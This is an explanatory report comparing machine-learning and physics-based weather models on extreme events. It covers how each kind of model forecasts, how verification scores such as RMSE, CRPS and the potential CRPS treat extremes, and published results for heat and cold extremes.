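# Do machine-learning weather models forecast extreme events better than physics-based models, and how does each depend on past weather?

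## How do the two kinds of weather model make a forecast?

Learned weather models are neural networks that predict the weather from patterns in decades of past weather, while physics-based models compute it from the equations of motion, heat and moisture. Learned models now forecast most heat and cold extremes and the tracks of tropical cyclones better. Physics-based models still do better on the peak strength of the most intense events, and results for heavy rain are mixed. Physics-based models also lead in most published tests on record-breaking weather, but there are few such tests, and almost all of them used an older type of learned model. These findings come from *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather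 Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) scored the forecasts differently and mostly found learned models ahead, even at record thresholds.

The physics-based approach is the older one. The Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed computing the weather in 1904, Jule Charney and colleagues ran the first computer forecast in 1950, and operational systems followed in the 1960s (Shipway, Bain and colleagues, 2026, *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate*). Better observations and faster computers then added roughly a day per decade to the useful lead time, which is the interval between the start of a forecast and the moment it is for. A five-day forecast today is therefore about as good as a four-day forecast was ten years ago. Learned models broke this pattern from 2022 on. By February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range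 Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics-based forecasts are the usual benchmark, was running its own learned model as a regular service.

### A forecast from the equations

Suppose ECMWF starts a forecast at midnight UTC on Monday, and someone in Lyon wants to know the temperature at midday on Friday. The lead time is 108 hours.

A forecast begins with an estimate of the whole atmosphere at the starting time. Satellites, weather stations, aircraft and ships take measurements, but these leave gaps, especially over the oceans and high above the ground. ECMWF fills the gaps with a short forecast from its previous run. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) outlines the method, called four-dimensional variational data assimilation, which looks for the state of the atmosphere that best fits both the short forecast and the measurements. The result, called the analysis, is the best available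 estimate of the current weather.

The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), ECMWF's physics-based model, holds the analysis as numbers on a grid. The points lie about 9 km apart, on 137 levels from the ground upwards, and each carries values for wind, temperature, humidity and so on. The computer then works out how every value changes over the next few minutes. Wind carrying cold air gives the simplest case. If the wind blows at 10 metres per second from a region where the air gets 1 °C colder every 100 km, the temperature at a fixed point falls by

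10 m/s × 1 °C / 100,000 m = 0.0001 °C per second,

or about 0.36 °C an hour. Sunshine, condensation and rising or sinking air add further terms. The model sums them, moves the clock forward one step and begins again from the new values, many hundreds of times, until it reaches Friday noon. The output for Lyon is the value at the nearest grid points. Processes smaller than the grid, such as single clouds, enter through approximate rules that meteorologists call parameterisations.

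With a finer grid, the model would depend less on those rules, but halving the distance between points takes roughly eight times the computing power, according to Shipway and colleagues. There are four times as many columns of air to compute, and the time step has to be shorter as well.

### The same forecast from a neural network

A learned model contains none of these equations. Its developers train it on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made from archived observations and one fixed model. Nearly all of them use ERA5, which ECMWF made with an older version of the IFS. (The first data from its successor, ERA6, are due at the end of 2027, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026).) ERA5 has a spacing of about 31 km, so one of its cells covers the area of about twelve cells in the current IFS. A narrow band of violent wind or rain is therefore weaker in the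 training data than it was on the ground.

The developers cut this record into examples, each with an input and a correct answer. For AIFS, ECMWF's own learned model, the input is a pair of global weather states six hours apart, and the answer is the state six hours later:

forecast(t + 6 h) = f( state(t − 6 h), state(t) )

Here f is the neural network, with a very large number of adjustable weights. A loss function measures the gap between the network's forecast and the true ERA5 state as a single number, commonly the average squared error over all places and variables. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce this number. ECMWF took 300,000 such steps on ERA5 for the current ensemble version of AIFS, according to its model card, *AIFS ENS v2*. There is less weather to learn from than that number suggests. FuXi, a Chinese learned model, had 39 years of six-hourly data, or roughly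 57,000 snapshots of the globe, with only 39 summers for any one place. The choice of loss also matters for extremes, because minimizing squared error favors smoothed forecasts with muted extremes.

To forecast Friday noon, the network runs repeatedly on its own output. The first round gives a forecast for Monday at 06 UTC, which becomes part of the next input, and after 18 rounds the model reaches hour 108. Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so it needs only four daily rounds and two six-hour rounds, and errors have fewer chances to build up. FuXi uses three networks tuned for successive five-day ranges, also to limit the build-up of errors.

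Most learned models take their first input from a physics-based analysis. ECMWF starts AIFS from IFS initial conditions, thinned to the coarser grid, and used no observations directly to train the current ensemble version. In 2026, the older AIFS ensemble gave worse forecasts when ECMWF started it from trial data of a new IFS version, so ECMWF upgraded both systems on the same day. The training data also depend on a physics-based model, which produced ERA5. Comparing learned and physics-based models therefore means comparing two ways of carrying a forecast forward from much the same starting point, and an error in that starting point can spoil both forecasts.

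Some developers are making machine-learning models less dependent on analyses and reanalyses. WeatherNext 3, which Google released in late summer 2026, uses hourly satellite images as well as two ECMWF analyses. The images add more recent information, because an analysis is between 6 and 12 hours old by the time a forecaster can use it, as Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *WeatherNext 3*. ECMWF has gone further with a prototype called AI-DOP, which forecasts from the latest 30 hours of observations, processed in six-hour windows. It uses no analysis to start the forecast and no reanalysis in training. AI-DOP now runs daily in real time, but on only part of the available observations.

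### One forecast or many

The Lyon forecast so far is deterministic, meaning it gives one value for each place and time. But the analysis is never exact, and small errors in it grow over time. Forecasters therefore also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts, called members, for the same time whose spread expresses the uncertainty. If 13 of 51 members put Lyon above 38 °C on Friday, the raw probability is about 25%. A single run would give one temperature, such as 36 °C or 39 °C, without showing how uncertain it is. This is a serious limitation for rare events, because several days ahead a dangerous outcome may appear in only a few members.

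The physics-based ensemble gets its spread from slightly different starting states and from small random changes to the approximate rules. Learned ensembles use random noise inside the network, in one of two designs. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model, which starts each step with noise and refines it into a weather map over many passes. AIFS ENS and Google's WeatherNext models 2 and 3 need only one pass per step for each member. Their developers trained them on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), or a variant of it, which measures the error of a whole set of forecasts. A lower score is better, and a set that is too narrow or too wide gets a higher one. ECMWF reports that in its tests the one-pass design was more accurate than diffusion and needed less computing power.

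### The systems in the comparisons

Most studies in the rest of the report involve the systems below. A 0.25° grid has a spacing of about 28 km at the equator, close to ERA5's.

| System | Type | Training data | Grid | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (ECMWF) | Physics-based, single | None | 9 km | Runs on under the name "Control" |
| IFS ensemble (ECMWF) | Physics-based, ensemble | None | 9 km (18 km before June 2023) | Operational |
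| GraphCast (Google DeepMind) | Learned, single | ERA5, 1979–2019 | 0.25° | ECMWF ended its test runs in May 2026 |
| Pangu-Weather (Huawei) | Learned, single | ERA5, 1979–2017 | 0.25° | ECMWF ended its test runs in May 2026 |
| FuXi (Fudan University) | Learned, single | ERA5, 39 years | 0.25° | Research benchmark |
| Aurora (Microsoft) | Learned, single | Mix of reanalyses, forecasts and climate simulations | 0.25° and 0.1° | ECMWF ended its test runs in May 2026 |
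| GenCast (Google DeepMind) | Learned, ensemble | ERA5, 1979–2018 | 0.25° | Two newer Google models have followed |
| WeatherNext 2 (Google) | Learned, ensemble of 64 | ERA5 and ECMWF analyses, from 1979 | 0.25° | WeatherNext 3 has followed |
| AIFS (ECMWF) | Learned, single and ensemble of 51 | Ensemble version: ERA5, 1979–2022, then ECMWF analyses, 2018–2024 | 31 km | Operational, version 2 since May 2026 |

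HRES, the benchmark in most published tests, was ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast at a time when the ensemble ran on a coarser grid. The ensemble moved to the same resolution in June 2023. From November 2024, HRES and the ensemble's unperturbed "control" member were the same computation, and in May 2026 ECMWF dropped the duplicate and kept the name "Control" (Altintas, Kuilman and colleagues, 2026, *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*). The forecast still runs under that name and has improved since most studies tested it.

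The machine-learning models in the table have become outdated faster than the physics-based ones. Much of the evidence on extremes concerns GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which date from 2022 and 2023 and each produce a single forecast. Findings about them may not apply to later machine-learning models that produce ensembles of forecasts.

### What counts as extreme

Studies use the word in three senses, and part of the disagreement between them comes from mixing the three up.

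In the mildest sense, an extreme is a value beyond a high percentile for the place and season, such as a summer day in Lyon hotter than 99% of summer days there. A 39-year training record holds about 3,600 summer days for each place, so a network has some 36 days beyond the 99th percentile to learn from.

A stricter definition requires a value beyond the local record. In April 2024, Dubai had roughly twice as much rain as the highest amount in the training data for its region. Sun and colleagues, whose work Messori and colleagues discuss, found that GraphCast and AIFS still forecast the event up to eight days ahead. They attribute this to dynamically similar storms elsewhere in the world, which were in the models' global training data.

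In the third sense, the event exceeds anything in the training set, anywhere, so the model has no comparable example to learn from. Clean cases are rare, so the same group created one by removing the strong tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, a learned model from Nvidia and academic partners. They then gave the model storms that grew to Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale, and it struggled to predict them. Physics-based models have no equivalent limit, because their equations also apply to wind speeds that have never been recorded, though a coarse grid or a poor approximate rule can still make them miss the peak.

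### Average scores, then and now

Learned models first became known for their average skill. In 2023, GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 targets, each a combination of variable, height and lead time. GenCast then outperformed the IFS ensemble, which is harder to beat, on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. Google has since reported that WeatherNext 2 beats GenCast on 99.9% of its targets, and WeatherNext 3 improves on WeatherNext 2 by roughly another 5% for the upper atmosphere at medium range. Rasp and colleagues equate that 5% with six hours of extra lead time. This gain took little more than a year, compared with two and a half years at the earlier pace of one day per decade.

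The same paper compares the models that were in service between 1 July and 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3's errors for the upper atmosphere were about 10% lower than the AIFS ensemble's in the first week of the forecast. Six weeks in one season is a small sample, and the developers ran the test themselves. Google also says WeatherNext 3 ranked first among global models in live tests by Brightband, an outside company.

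ECMWF's figures for its own two systems are perhaps the most informative, since the centre builds both and has little reason to favour either. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that AIFS typically has errors 5–15% lower than the IFS at medium range, and fewer large errors in temperature. ECMWF still keeps the IFS, which its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes as indispensable for high-resolution fields, because AIFS is limited to a 31 km grid.

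These averages are not enough to judge how well the models forecast extremes, because they cover the whole globe and every day of the test period, and nearly all of those days are ordinary. For rain, Rasp and colleagues report large gains for WeatherNext 3, but they tested skill at different rain rates only up to 4 mm in six hours, a moderate fall, because heavier rain was too rare in the data to score reliably. They leave the comparison for flood-causing rain to future work.

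## How is skill at forecasting extreme events measured?

Comparing forecasts only on days when an extreme occurred gives misleading results, because a forecast that exaggerates every day's weather does well on the extreme days. Scoring all days by root mean square error (RMSE), the usual measure, favours forecasts whose peaks are too low. The result also depends on which dataset researchers treat as the real weather. Messori and colleagues attribute much of the apparent disagreement between studies to choices like these.

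### Why squared error smooths a forecast

RMSE is the square root of the average squared error:

RMSE = √ mean( (forecast − outcome)² )

Squaring makes large errors count heavily, so that one error of 4 °C adds as much as sixteen errors of 1 °C.

Suppose a storm will bring 30 m/s winds to one of two neighbouring towns, each equally likely, while the other has 10 m/s. A forecaster who picks the wrong town is 20 m/s too high in one and 20 m/s too low in the other, so the squared errors add up to 800. Forecasting no storm, with 10 m/s in both towns, gives only 400. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a misplaced storm counts as an error both where it was forecast and where it struck. Forecasting 20 m/s for both towns has the lowest expected squared error, 200 wherever the storm goes, while picking a town gives either 0 or 800, an average of 400.

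The 20 m/s is the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes still possible given the available information. It has the lowest expected squared error of any single value, so a network trained on squared error learns to forecast it, even though neither town will have a wind of 20 m/s.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive how strong the smoothing should be. Let the real weather vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Let the forecast have a standard deviation of a and a correlation of r with the real weather. The expected squared error is then

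a² + 1 − 2ar,

which is lowest when a = r. If the correlation is 0.9, the best forecast has 90% of the real variation, and if the correlation is 0.5, it has half. In the second case a forecast with fully realistic variation scores 1.0, which is no better than forecasting the long-term average every day. The damped forecast scores 0.75.

Correlation falls with lead time, first for small features such as fronts and bands of strong wind, so these are the first to fade in a forecast trained on squared error. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) tested cloud forecasts and found that those from networks trained on squared error were smoother after three hours than after one, mainly at scales below 100 km. Forecasts from a physics-based model kept the same amount of fine detail throughout.

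Subich and colleagues found that GraphCast had an effective resolution of 1,250 km, although its grid points lie about 28 km apart. Effective resolution is roughly the smallest scale at which a forecast still varies as much as the real atmosphere. GraphCast's forecast of the February 2022 storm Eunice, made three and a half days ahead, was too weak and too smooth. The researchers retrained the model with a modified loss function, which has one term for the amount of variation at each scale and another for how well the pattern matches, so that weakening features the model cannot predict no longer improves its score. Retraining took about 26 days on a single graphics processor, whereas training a model of this size from scratch typically takes about a year. It brought the effective resolution to 160 km and improved forecasts of cyclone strength and strong surface winds. Much of GraphCast's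 smoothing was therefore a result of its loss function.

HRES computes one possible future, with the storm at full strength in one place, so it incurs the double penalty when the place is wrong. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that comparing HRES with a learned model trained on squared error is not like for like, because one is a possible state of the atmosphere and the other is an average over many. The average has an advantage on RMSE even when the model behind it is no better at predicting the weather. GraphCast kept its lead over HRES when its developers repeated their comparison with both forecasts optimally blurred, so this advantage does not fully explain the learned models' good RMSE.

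Learned ensembles have much less of this problem, because an individual member can contain a storm at full strength.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging weather forecasts only on extreme days makes even the best possible forecasts look biased. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that reviews its demand forecasts only on days when the strawberries sell out, and so concludes that the forecasts were too low.

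An invented case shows the size of the effect. Let Y be how far the temperature departs from normal, in °C, and split it into two independent parts:

Y = S + N

S, the part a forecaster can predict, has a variance of 9, and N, the part nobody can predict, has a variance of 1. Both are normally distributed around zero. The conditional mean is then S, and no forecast has a lower RMSE over all cases.

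Days when Y turns out to be 10 °C usually combine a strong predictable signal, S, with a positive N. Because S accounts for nine tenths of the variance, it accounts on average for nine tenths of the departure, so the ideal forecast averages 9 °C on those days. On days when Y is 5 °C, it averages 4.5 °C. The shortfall doubles from 0.5 °C to 1 °C as the event doubles in size, even though nothing is wrong with the forecast.

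The table compares S with two alternatives. One multiplies every forecast by 1.1. The other is a single simulated run, S + N′, where N′ has the same variance as N but is independent of it. A physics-based run resembles this because it contains realistic weather down to small scales but can get the unpredictable part right only by luck.

| Forecast | Average when Y = 10 | RMSE when Y = 10 | RMSE over all cases | Share of cases above 6 |
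|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal mean, S | 9.0 | 1.38 | 1.00 | 2.3% |
| Exaggerated, 1.1S | 9.9 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 3.5% |
| Single run, S + N′ | 9.0 | 1.70 | 1.41 | 2.9% |
| Real outcome, Y | 10.0 | – | – | 2.9% |

The exaggerated forecast scores better on the extreme days and worse overall. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and demonstrated it with a simulation. One simulated forecaster added 2.5 to every forecast and had a mean squared error of 6.96, against 0.67 for the perfect forecaster. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the same forecaster had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

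The single run exceeds 6 °C exactly as often as the real temperature does, while S exceeds it too rarely, so averaging explains why a learned model trained on squared error forecasts too few extremes. But when Y is 10, the single run also averages 9, so averaging alone does not explain why a learned model would fall further short of observed extremes than a physics-based run. If a study finds such a gap, something else must contribute, such as a finer grid, a bias, or more information in one of the forecasts.

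For record-breaking heat in 2022, Wessel and colleagues found that HRES forecast higher temperatures than the mean of the physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of cases. They attribute this to the fact that a single run does not shrink towards the mean. In the example, however, a single run is above the mean only half the time, even on the hottest days, so the 80% probably has further causes. HRES still had a finer grid than the ensemble in 2022, and Wessel and colleagues judged both against the analysis from which HRES starts.

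The dilemma gets worse as weather becomes harder to predict, and it almost disappears when nearly everything is predictable. If S and N each had a variance of 5, as they might at a longer lead time, the ideal forecast would average only 5 on days when Y was 10.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version that does not require normal distributions. For a given forecast situation, the ideal mean forecast is on average lower than the outcomes that exceed a threshold, and raising the threshold never reduces this shortfall. Real studies pool many places and dates, so their curves need not follow this rule exactly. Still, a shortfall that grows with the size of the event is not enough to show that a learned model cannot forecast beyond its training data, because a model without that limit could have the same shortfall.

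Selecting days by the forecast avoids the bias. On days when S is 9, Y averages 9. But this selection leaves out extremes that the forecast missed, so researchers need scores that cover all days while emphasizing the extreme range.

### Scores for probability forecasts

The simplest such score is the Brier score, which measures forecasts of whether an event will happen:

Brier score = mean( (p − o)² )

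Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A lower score is better. For the 25% chance of more than 38 °C in Lyon, the day's score is (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56 if Lyon passes 38 °C and 0.25² = 0.06 if it doesn't. Over four such days, one of them hot, the average is 0.19. A forecaster who exaggerated and gave 50% each time would score 0.25 every day, which is better than 0.56 on the hot day but worse than the 0.19 average over all four. Statisticians call such a score proper because a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities.

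The CRPS, which developers also use to train some learned ensembles, extends the Brier score from one threshold to all of them:

CRPS = ∫ ( F(z) − 1{y ≤ z} )² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, y is the outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble, a simpler formula gives the same result:

CRPS = (average distance between members and outcome) − ½ (average distance between members)

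Suppose four members forecast 35, 36, 37 and 40 °C, and the outcome is 39 °C. The members are 4, 3, 2 and 1 °C away, or 2.5 °C on average. The average distance between members, counting each member's zero distance to itself, is 2 °C. The CRPS subtracts half of that distance from the average error, giving 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 °C. If a forecaster replaced the ensemble with its mean of 37 °C, there would be no spread to subtract, and the CRPS would be 2 °C. Studies often use a "fair" version, which includes a small correction so that ensembles of different sizes can be compared.

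The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only the part of the integral above a chosen threshold t:

twCRPS = ∫ from t to ∞ ( F(z) − 1{y ≤ z} )² dz

This is the same as raising every value below t to t and then computing the ordinary CRPS. With a threshold of 38 °C, the four members become 38, 38, 38 and 40, and the score for an outcome of 39 °C is 0.625. For an outcome of 36 °C it is 0.125, a small penalty for the member that forecast 40 °C when nothing extreme happened. The score therefore penalizes both missed extremes and false alarms. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, it restored the perfect forecaster's lead over the one who added 2.5 every time, with scores of 0.018 and 0.575.

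Researchers usually report these numbers as a skill score relative to a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (model's score / reference's score)

A skill of 20% over the IFS ensemble means a score 20% lower than the ensemble's. Skill can rise because the model gets better or because the ensemble gets worse. Because extremes are rare, most cases in the average are days without one, and a model can gain a lot just by giving low probabilities on those days. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on record heat two days ahead came from cases in which no record fell. Fewer false alarms are an improvement, but they do not show that the model forecasts the records themselves better.

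### Calibration, precision and recall

A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as it implies. Of all the days given a 30% chance of extreme heat, about 30% should turn out extremely hot. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If Lyon passes 38 °C on 1% of summer days, a forecaster can be calibrated by forecasting a 1% chance every summer day, but that wouldn't help anyone decide when to issue a warning.

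The Brier score can be split to show both qualities:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the penalty for poor calibration, so smaller is better. Resolution measures how well the forecast separates days when the event is likely from days when it is not. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) found that, for higher thresholds on day four, a learned ensemble from ECMWF had better resolution but worse reliability than MOGREPS-UK, the UK Met Office's regional physics-based ensemble. A blend of the two had better resolution than either at every lead time.

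Some studies compare the number of extreme events forecast with the number observed. Van Velthoven and colleagues divide forecast events by observed events, and Wessel and colleagues do the reverse. A ratio of 1.5 therefore means too many forecast extremes in the first study and too few in the second. A ratio of 1 does not prove good calibration, because too many forecast extremes in one region can cancel out too few in another.

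Forecasts that only give a yes or no need other measures:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

In a summer with 10 extremely hot days, a model that forecasts 6 and gets 5 right has a precision of 83% and a recall of 50%. A second model that forecasts 14 and gets 8 right has a precision of 57% and a recall of 80%. The critical success index, another common measure, divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. The first model scores 45% and the second 50%.

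Which model is more useful depends on how much protection costs compared with the damage. Messori and colleagues describe a cost analysis by Olivetti and colleagues for extreme temperature and wind. HRES, which missed fewer events, was more valuable where protection is relatively cheap. AIFS, which raised fewer false alarms, was more valuable where it is relatively expensive.

Forecasters can also adjust the balance by changing the forecast temperature at which they issue a warning. If a smoothed model never forecasts more than 36 °C in Lyon, its recall for days above 38 °C is zero. But if the temperature usually exceeds 38 °C when the model forecasts 36 °C, a forecaster who knows this can issue a warning at 36 °C, so the forecast is useful even though it is too low.

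### The potential CRPS

In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) designed a score that measures this information. For one model, one place and one lead time, they pair about 700 forecasts with what happened. An algorithm then turns each forecast into a probability distribution, choosing the distributions that give the lowest possible average CRPS without ever letting a higher forecast lead to lower probabilities of high values. That lowest average is the potential CRPS.

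For example, a model forecasts 33, 34, 35 and 36 °C on four days, and the temperature passes 38 °C on the second and fourth. The second and third days break the rule, because the temperature passed 38 °C after the lower forecast but not after the higher one, so the algorithm pools them. The probabilities of passing 38 °C become 0%, 50%, 50% and 100%, which are informative even though the model never forecast a temperature that high.

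Potential CRPS depends only on the order of the forecasts, so S and 1.1S in the example with Y get the same score. Simple smoothing or exaggeration of this kind doesn't affect it. The single run S + N′ scores worse because its random part changes the order. Gneiting and colleagues tested the idea on four artificial forecasts that all contained the same information. The forecasts' RMSE ranged from 7.58 to 12.46, but all four had a potential CRPS of 3.52.

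The recalibration uses the same outcomes it is then scored on, which makes the result somewhat too good. In practice, this roughly offsets the extra information that a real ensemble has over a single forecast. The potential CRPS of HRES was close to the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble, slightly better one day ahead and somewhat worse seven to ten days ahead.

Biegert and colleagues extended the method to extremes by replacing the CRPS with its threshold-weighted form. Where the threshold changes from month to month, as it does for monthly records, they first subtract it from both the forecast and the outcome. Learned models mostly scored better than physics-based models under this method.

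The method corrects bias before scoring, so a model whose raw forecasts are far too mild can still score well, but someone who reads the raw forecast gets none of that benefit. It scores each grid point separately, so it does not measure whether a storm has a realistic shape or whether heat and drought coincide. The recalibrated distributions also contain only values that occurred in the data used to fit them. If a forecast centre fitted them on past years and applied them to the next, they would give a zero probability of breaking the record, and every model would get the same score on records. For records, the potential score therefore measures information that this method could not turn into a usable forecast. At the 1st and 99th percentiles, the order of the models largely held when Biegert and colleagues fitted the method to 2018 and 2019 and tested it on 2020.

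Another way to get probabilities from a deterministic model is to run it many times from slightly altered starting states. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) made 50-member ensembles this way from three learned models, including GraphCast and FuXi. Adding simple random noise to the starting states worked about as well as more elaborate methods. These ensembles still performed worse than the physics-based ensemble and AIFS ENS, so it is better to score a native ensemble directly where one exists.

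### What counts as the real weather

Every score compares a forecast with a reference for what happened, and global studies mostly use ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis. Both rely partly on short IFS forecasts. Suppose the IFS is 1 °C too warm over a forest with no weather stations. The analysis will be too warm there too, and an IFS forecast with the same error will be scored as having no error. A machine-learning model trained on ERA5 also learns ERA5's errors, so it scores better than it should when ERA5 is the reference.

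Van Velthoven and colleagues measured how much this matters for ordinary temperature forecasts made two days ahead over land in 2020. The forecasts are the same in both columns.

| Model | RMSE against ERA5 | RMSE against ECMWF's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1.60 °C | 0.96 °C |
| GraphCast | 0.98 °C | 1.36 °C |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.08 °C | 1.33 °C |
| FuXi | 1.02 °C | 1.41 °C |

HRES ranks last by a wide margin in the first column and first by a wide margin in the second. The reference datasets also differ in which events were extreme. For the same year, ERA5 contains 7,754 cases of record heat over land, counting each grid cell and time separately, and ECMWF's analysis contains 4,102, with 2,548 cases in both. Over tropical land, the highest temperatures are lower in ECMWF's analysis than in ERA5, so the March 2022 heatwave in India and Pakistan is clear in ERA5 but weak in the analysis.

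Recalibration, which adapts each forecast to the reference, reduces this problem but does not remove it. Gneiting and colleagues still found that the ranking of HRES, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather for temperature depended on the reference when the models had started from different data. Starting a forecast from ERA5 also gives it information that no real-time forecast could have, because ERA5 uses observations from several hours after the time it describes. The cleanest design is to start all models from the same analysis and score them against it. When Gneiting and colleagues did this with ECMWF's analysis, GraphCast beat HRES for temperature, wind and pressure at every lead time.

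Weather stations are more independent, but they are scarce over oceans and in poor countries. A thermometer also measures one spot, while a grid cell is an average over a large area, perhaps at a different height. Rasp and colleagues kept some stations out of WeatherNext 3's training, tested the model on those, and corrected the coarser temperature forecasts for differences in height. Station data can change the conclusion. Messori and colleagues point to learned models that do well against ERA5 but show no advantage over physics-based models at stations.

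Researchers usually check tropical cyclone forecasts against best-track data, which forecast agencies produce by reconstructing each storm's position and strength afterwards from all available observations. ERA5 is too coarse to capture the strongest winds near the centre, and Messori and colleagues note that conclusions about forecasts of cyclone strength can reverse depending on which of the two datasets is used.

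These references all approximate the true weather, so a result is more convincing if it holds against two of them. However, ERA5 and ECMWF's analysis are closely related and may share errors.

### What grid-point scores miss

The scores described so far all compare values at single points. A storm also has a size, sharp gradients and an internal structure, and its winds must be consistent with its pressure field. A forecast can be close at most points and still get these wrong. Some researchers therefore identify each storm as an object in both the forecast and the reference data, and compare the objects' size, strength and position. The two approaches can give different results, as they do for atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that cause many floods.

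Physical consistency has to be tested separately. High above the ground, wind speed is closely tied to how quickly pressure changes with distance, so a steep pressure gradient with weak winds suggests that the forecast is physically inconsistent. Messori and colleagues cite the windstorm Poly, for which the machine-learning model Bris missed the strongest winds near the centre and violated important balances of this kind.

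Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, tested such relationships systematically. They chose 820 heatwaves, cold spells, heavy rain events and landfalling tropical cyclones from 2022 to 2025, without looking at any forecasts. For each event they computed up to 15 physical quantities from a pool of 25, such as how fast the wind brings moisture into a region or how warm a cyclone's core is. They did the same with ERA5 and converted the difference into a score:

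score = 100 × exp( −(E / s)² )

The score depends on the size of the error, E, relative to a fixed scale, s, for each quantity. An error equal to the scale gives 37 points, and half that error gives 78. For cyclones, all quantities were measured relative to each storm's own centre, so a forecast with the right structure in the wrong place did not incur the double penalty of missing the storm in one place and predicting it in another.

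The comparison included six learned models and GFS, the main US physics-based model. Two forecasts of cyclone Meari differed by at most 10% in RMSE on each of 15 variables, but their physics scores were 9.5 points apart. A rain score alone would not show that, in heavy rain events, GraphCast was best at forecasting the amount of water vapour in the air, while FengWu, another learned model, was best at forecasting how the wind carried and concentrated it.

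The benchmark, like most others, uses ERA5 as its reference. The learned models may therefore score well partly because they reproduce storms as ERA5 represents them.

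## Which models forecast heat, cold, wind and rain extremes better?

Machine-learning models mostly forecast extreme heat and cold better than physics-based models, especially in the tropics and during the first five to seven days. They also forecast strong winds over wide areas well, but physics-based models are better at the peak winds inside storms. Neither type of global model is clearly better at forecasting heavy rain, and a finer grid often matters more than the type of model. These results apply to extremes that are rare at a given place but have precedents in the training data.

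The widest collection of evidence is the review by Messori and colleagues. On 30 October 2026 they searched Web of Science, a database of academic papers, for work on weather forecasting that mentions machine learning, AI or data-driven methods together with extremes or records. The search found 646 papers, excluding duplicates. They kept the 73 that compare machine-learning and physics-based forecasts quantitatively, cover extremes in enough detail, and are about weather at or near the ground no more than a few weeks ahead. About 30 of these concern hybrids, which combine the two kinds of model.

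The review's search would miss a paper on heatwaves or heavy rain unless the paper also used a word like "extreme" or "record". The review leaves out preprints, and journals publish slowly, so it has little on the newer learned models. Messori and Olivetti also wrote several of the reviewed studies themselves. Many of the extremes are fairly mild. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) notes that researchers often set the threshold at the 95th percentile to get enough cases. A place passes that level about 18 days a year.

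### Heat and cold

Early results favoured the learned models. GraphCast had higher precision and recall than HRES for extreme heat and cold at most lead times. In an ECMWF test that Messori and colleagues cite, Pangu-Weather forecast European winter cold about as well as HRES and was clearly better on warm summer days between the 75th and 90th percentiles.

In *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, Olivetti and Messori (2024) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES across the whole globe, using 702 forecasts from 2020, two a day. They started all three models from the same ECMWF analysis and scored them against ERA5 on a 1.5° grid, where each cell covers 36 of GraphCast's. The coarse grid removes most of HRES's advantage from its finer grid, and scoring against ERA5 favours the learned models.

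Over all days, GraphCast had a lower RMSE than HRES in every region and at every lead time from one to ten days. On the most extreme 5% of values worldwide, GraphCast still led on heat, cold and wind at most lead times. Pangu-Weather clearly led only on heat, one to three days ahead, and did worse than HRES on heat and wind at longer lead times. GraphCast led throughout in the tropics and the North Pacific. HRES beat both learned models on heat in North America and East Asia, on cold in Australia and New Zealand, and on heat and cold in Antarctica.

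These regional results depend on how the researchers chose the extremes. In the first method, they pooled all the values in a region, so "extreme heat" in North America mostly means summer in its hottest parts. The coldest 1% of values worldwide come largely from Antarctica, so they are a poor guide to cold spells in cities. In the second method, the researchers gave each grid point its own threshold. GraphCast beat HRES on Arctic heat with pooled values, but HRES did better near the Arctic with local thresholds. The second method is closer to what people mean by a heatwave, but it leaves only 36 values per grid point. At two forecasts a day, that is 18 days of weather, perhaps from two or three hot spells. Few of the local differences were statistically significant.

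The learned models did worse relative to HRES on extreme days and at longer lead times. Some of this would happen even if both kinds of forecast contained the same information. In the earlier example with Y = S + N, the ideal mean has an RMSE 29% lower than a single run over all cases, but only 19% lower when Y is 10. If only half of the variance is predictable, as at a longer lead time, the RMSE when Y is 10 is just 8% lower. But the ideal mean never has a higher RMSE than the single run, so HRES's better results on North American heat need another explanation.

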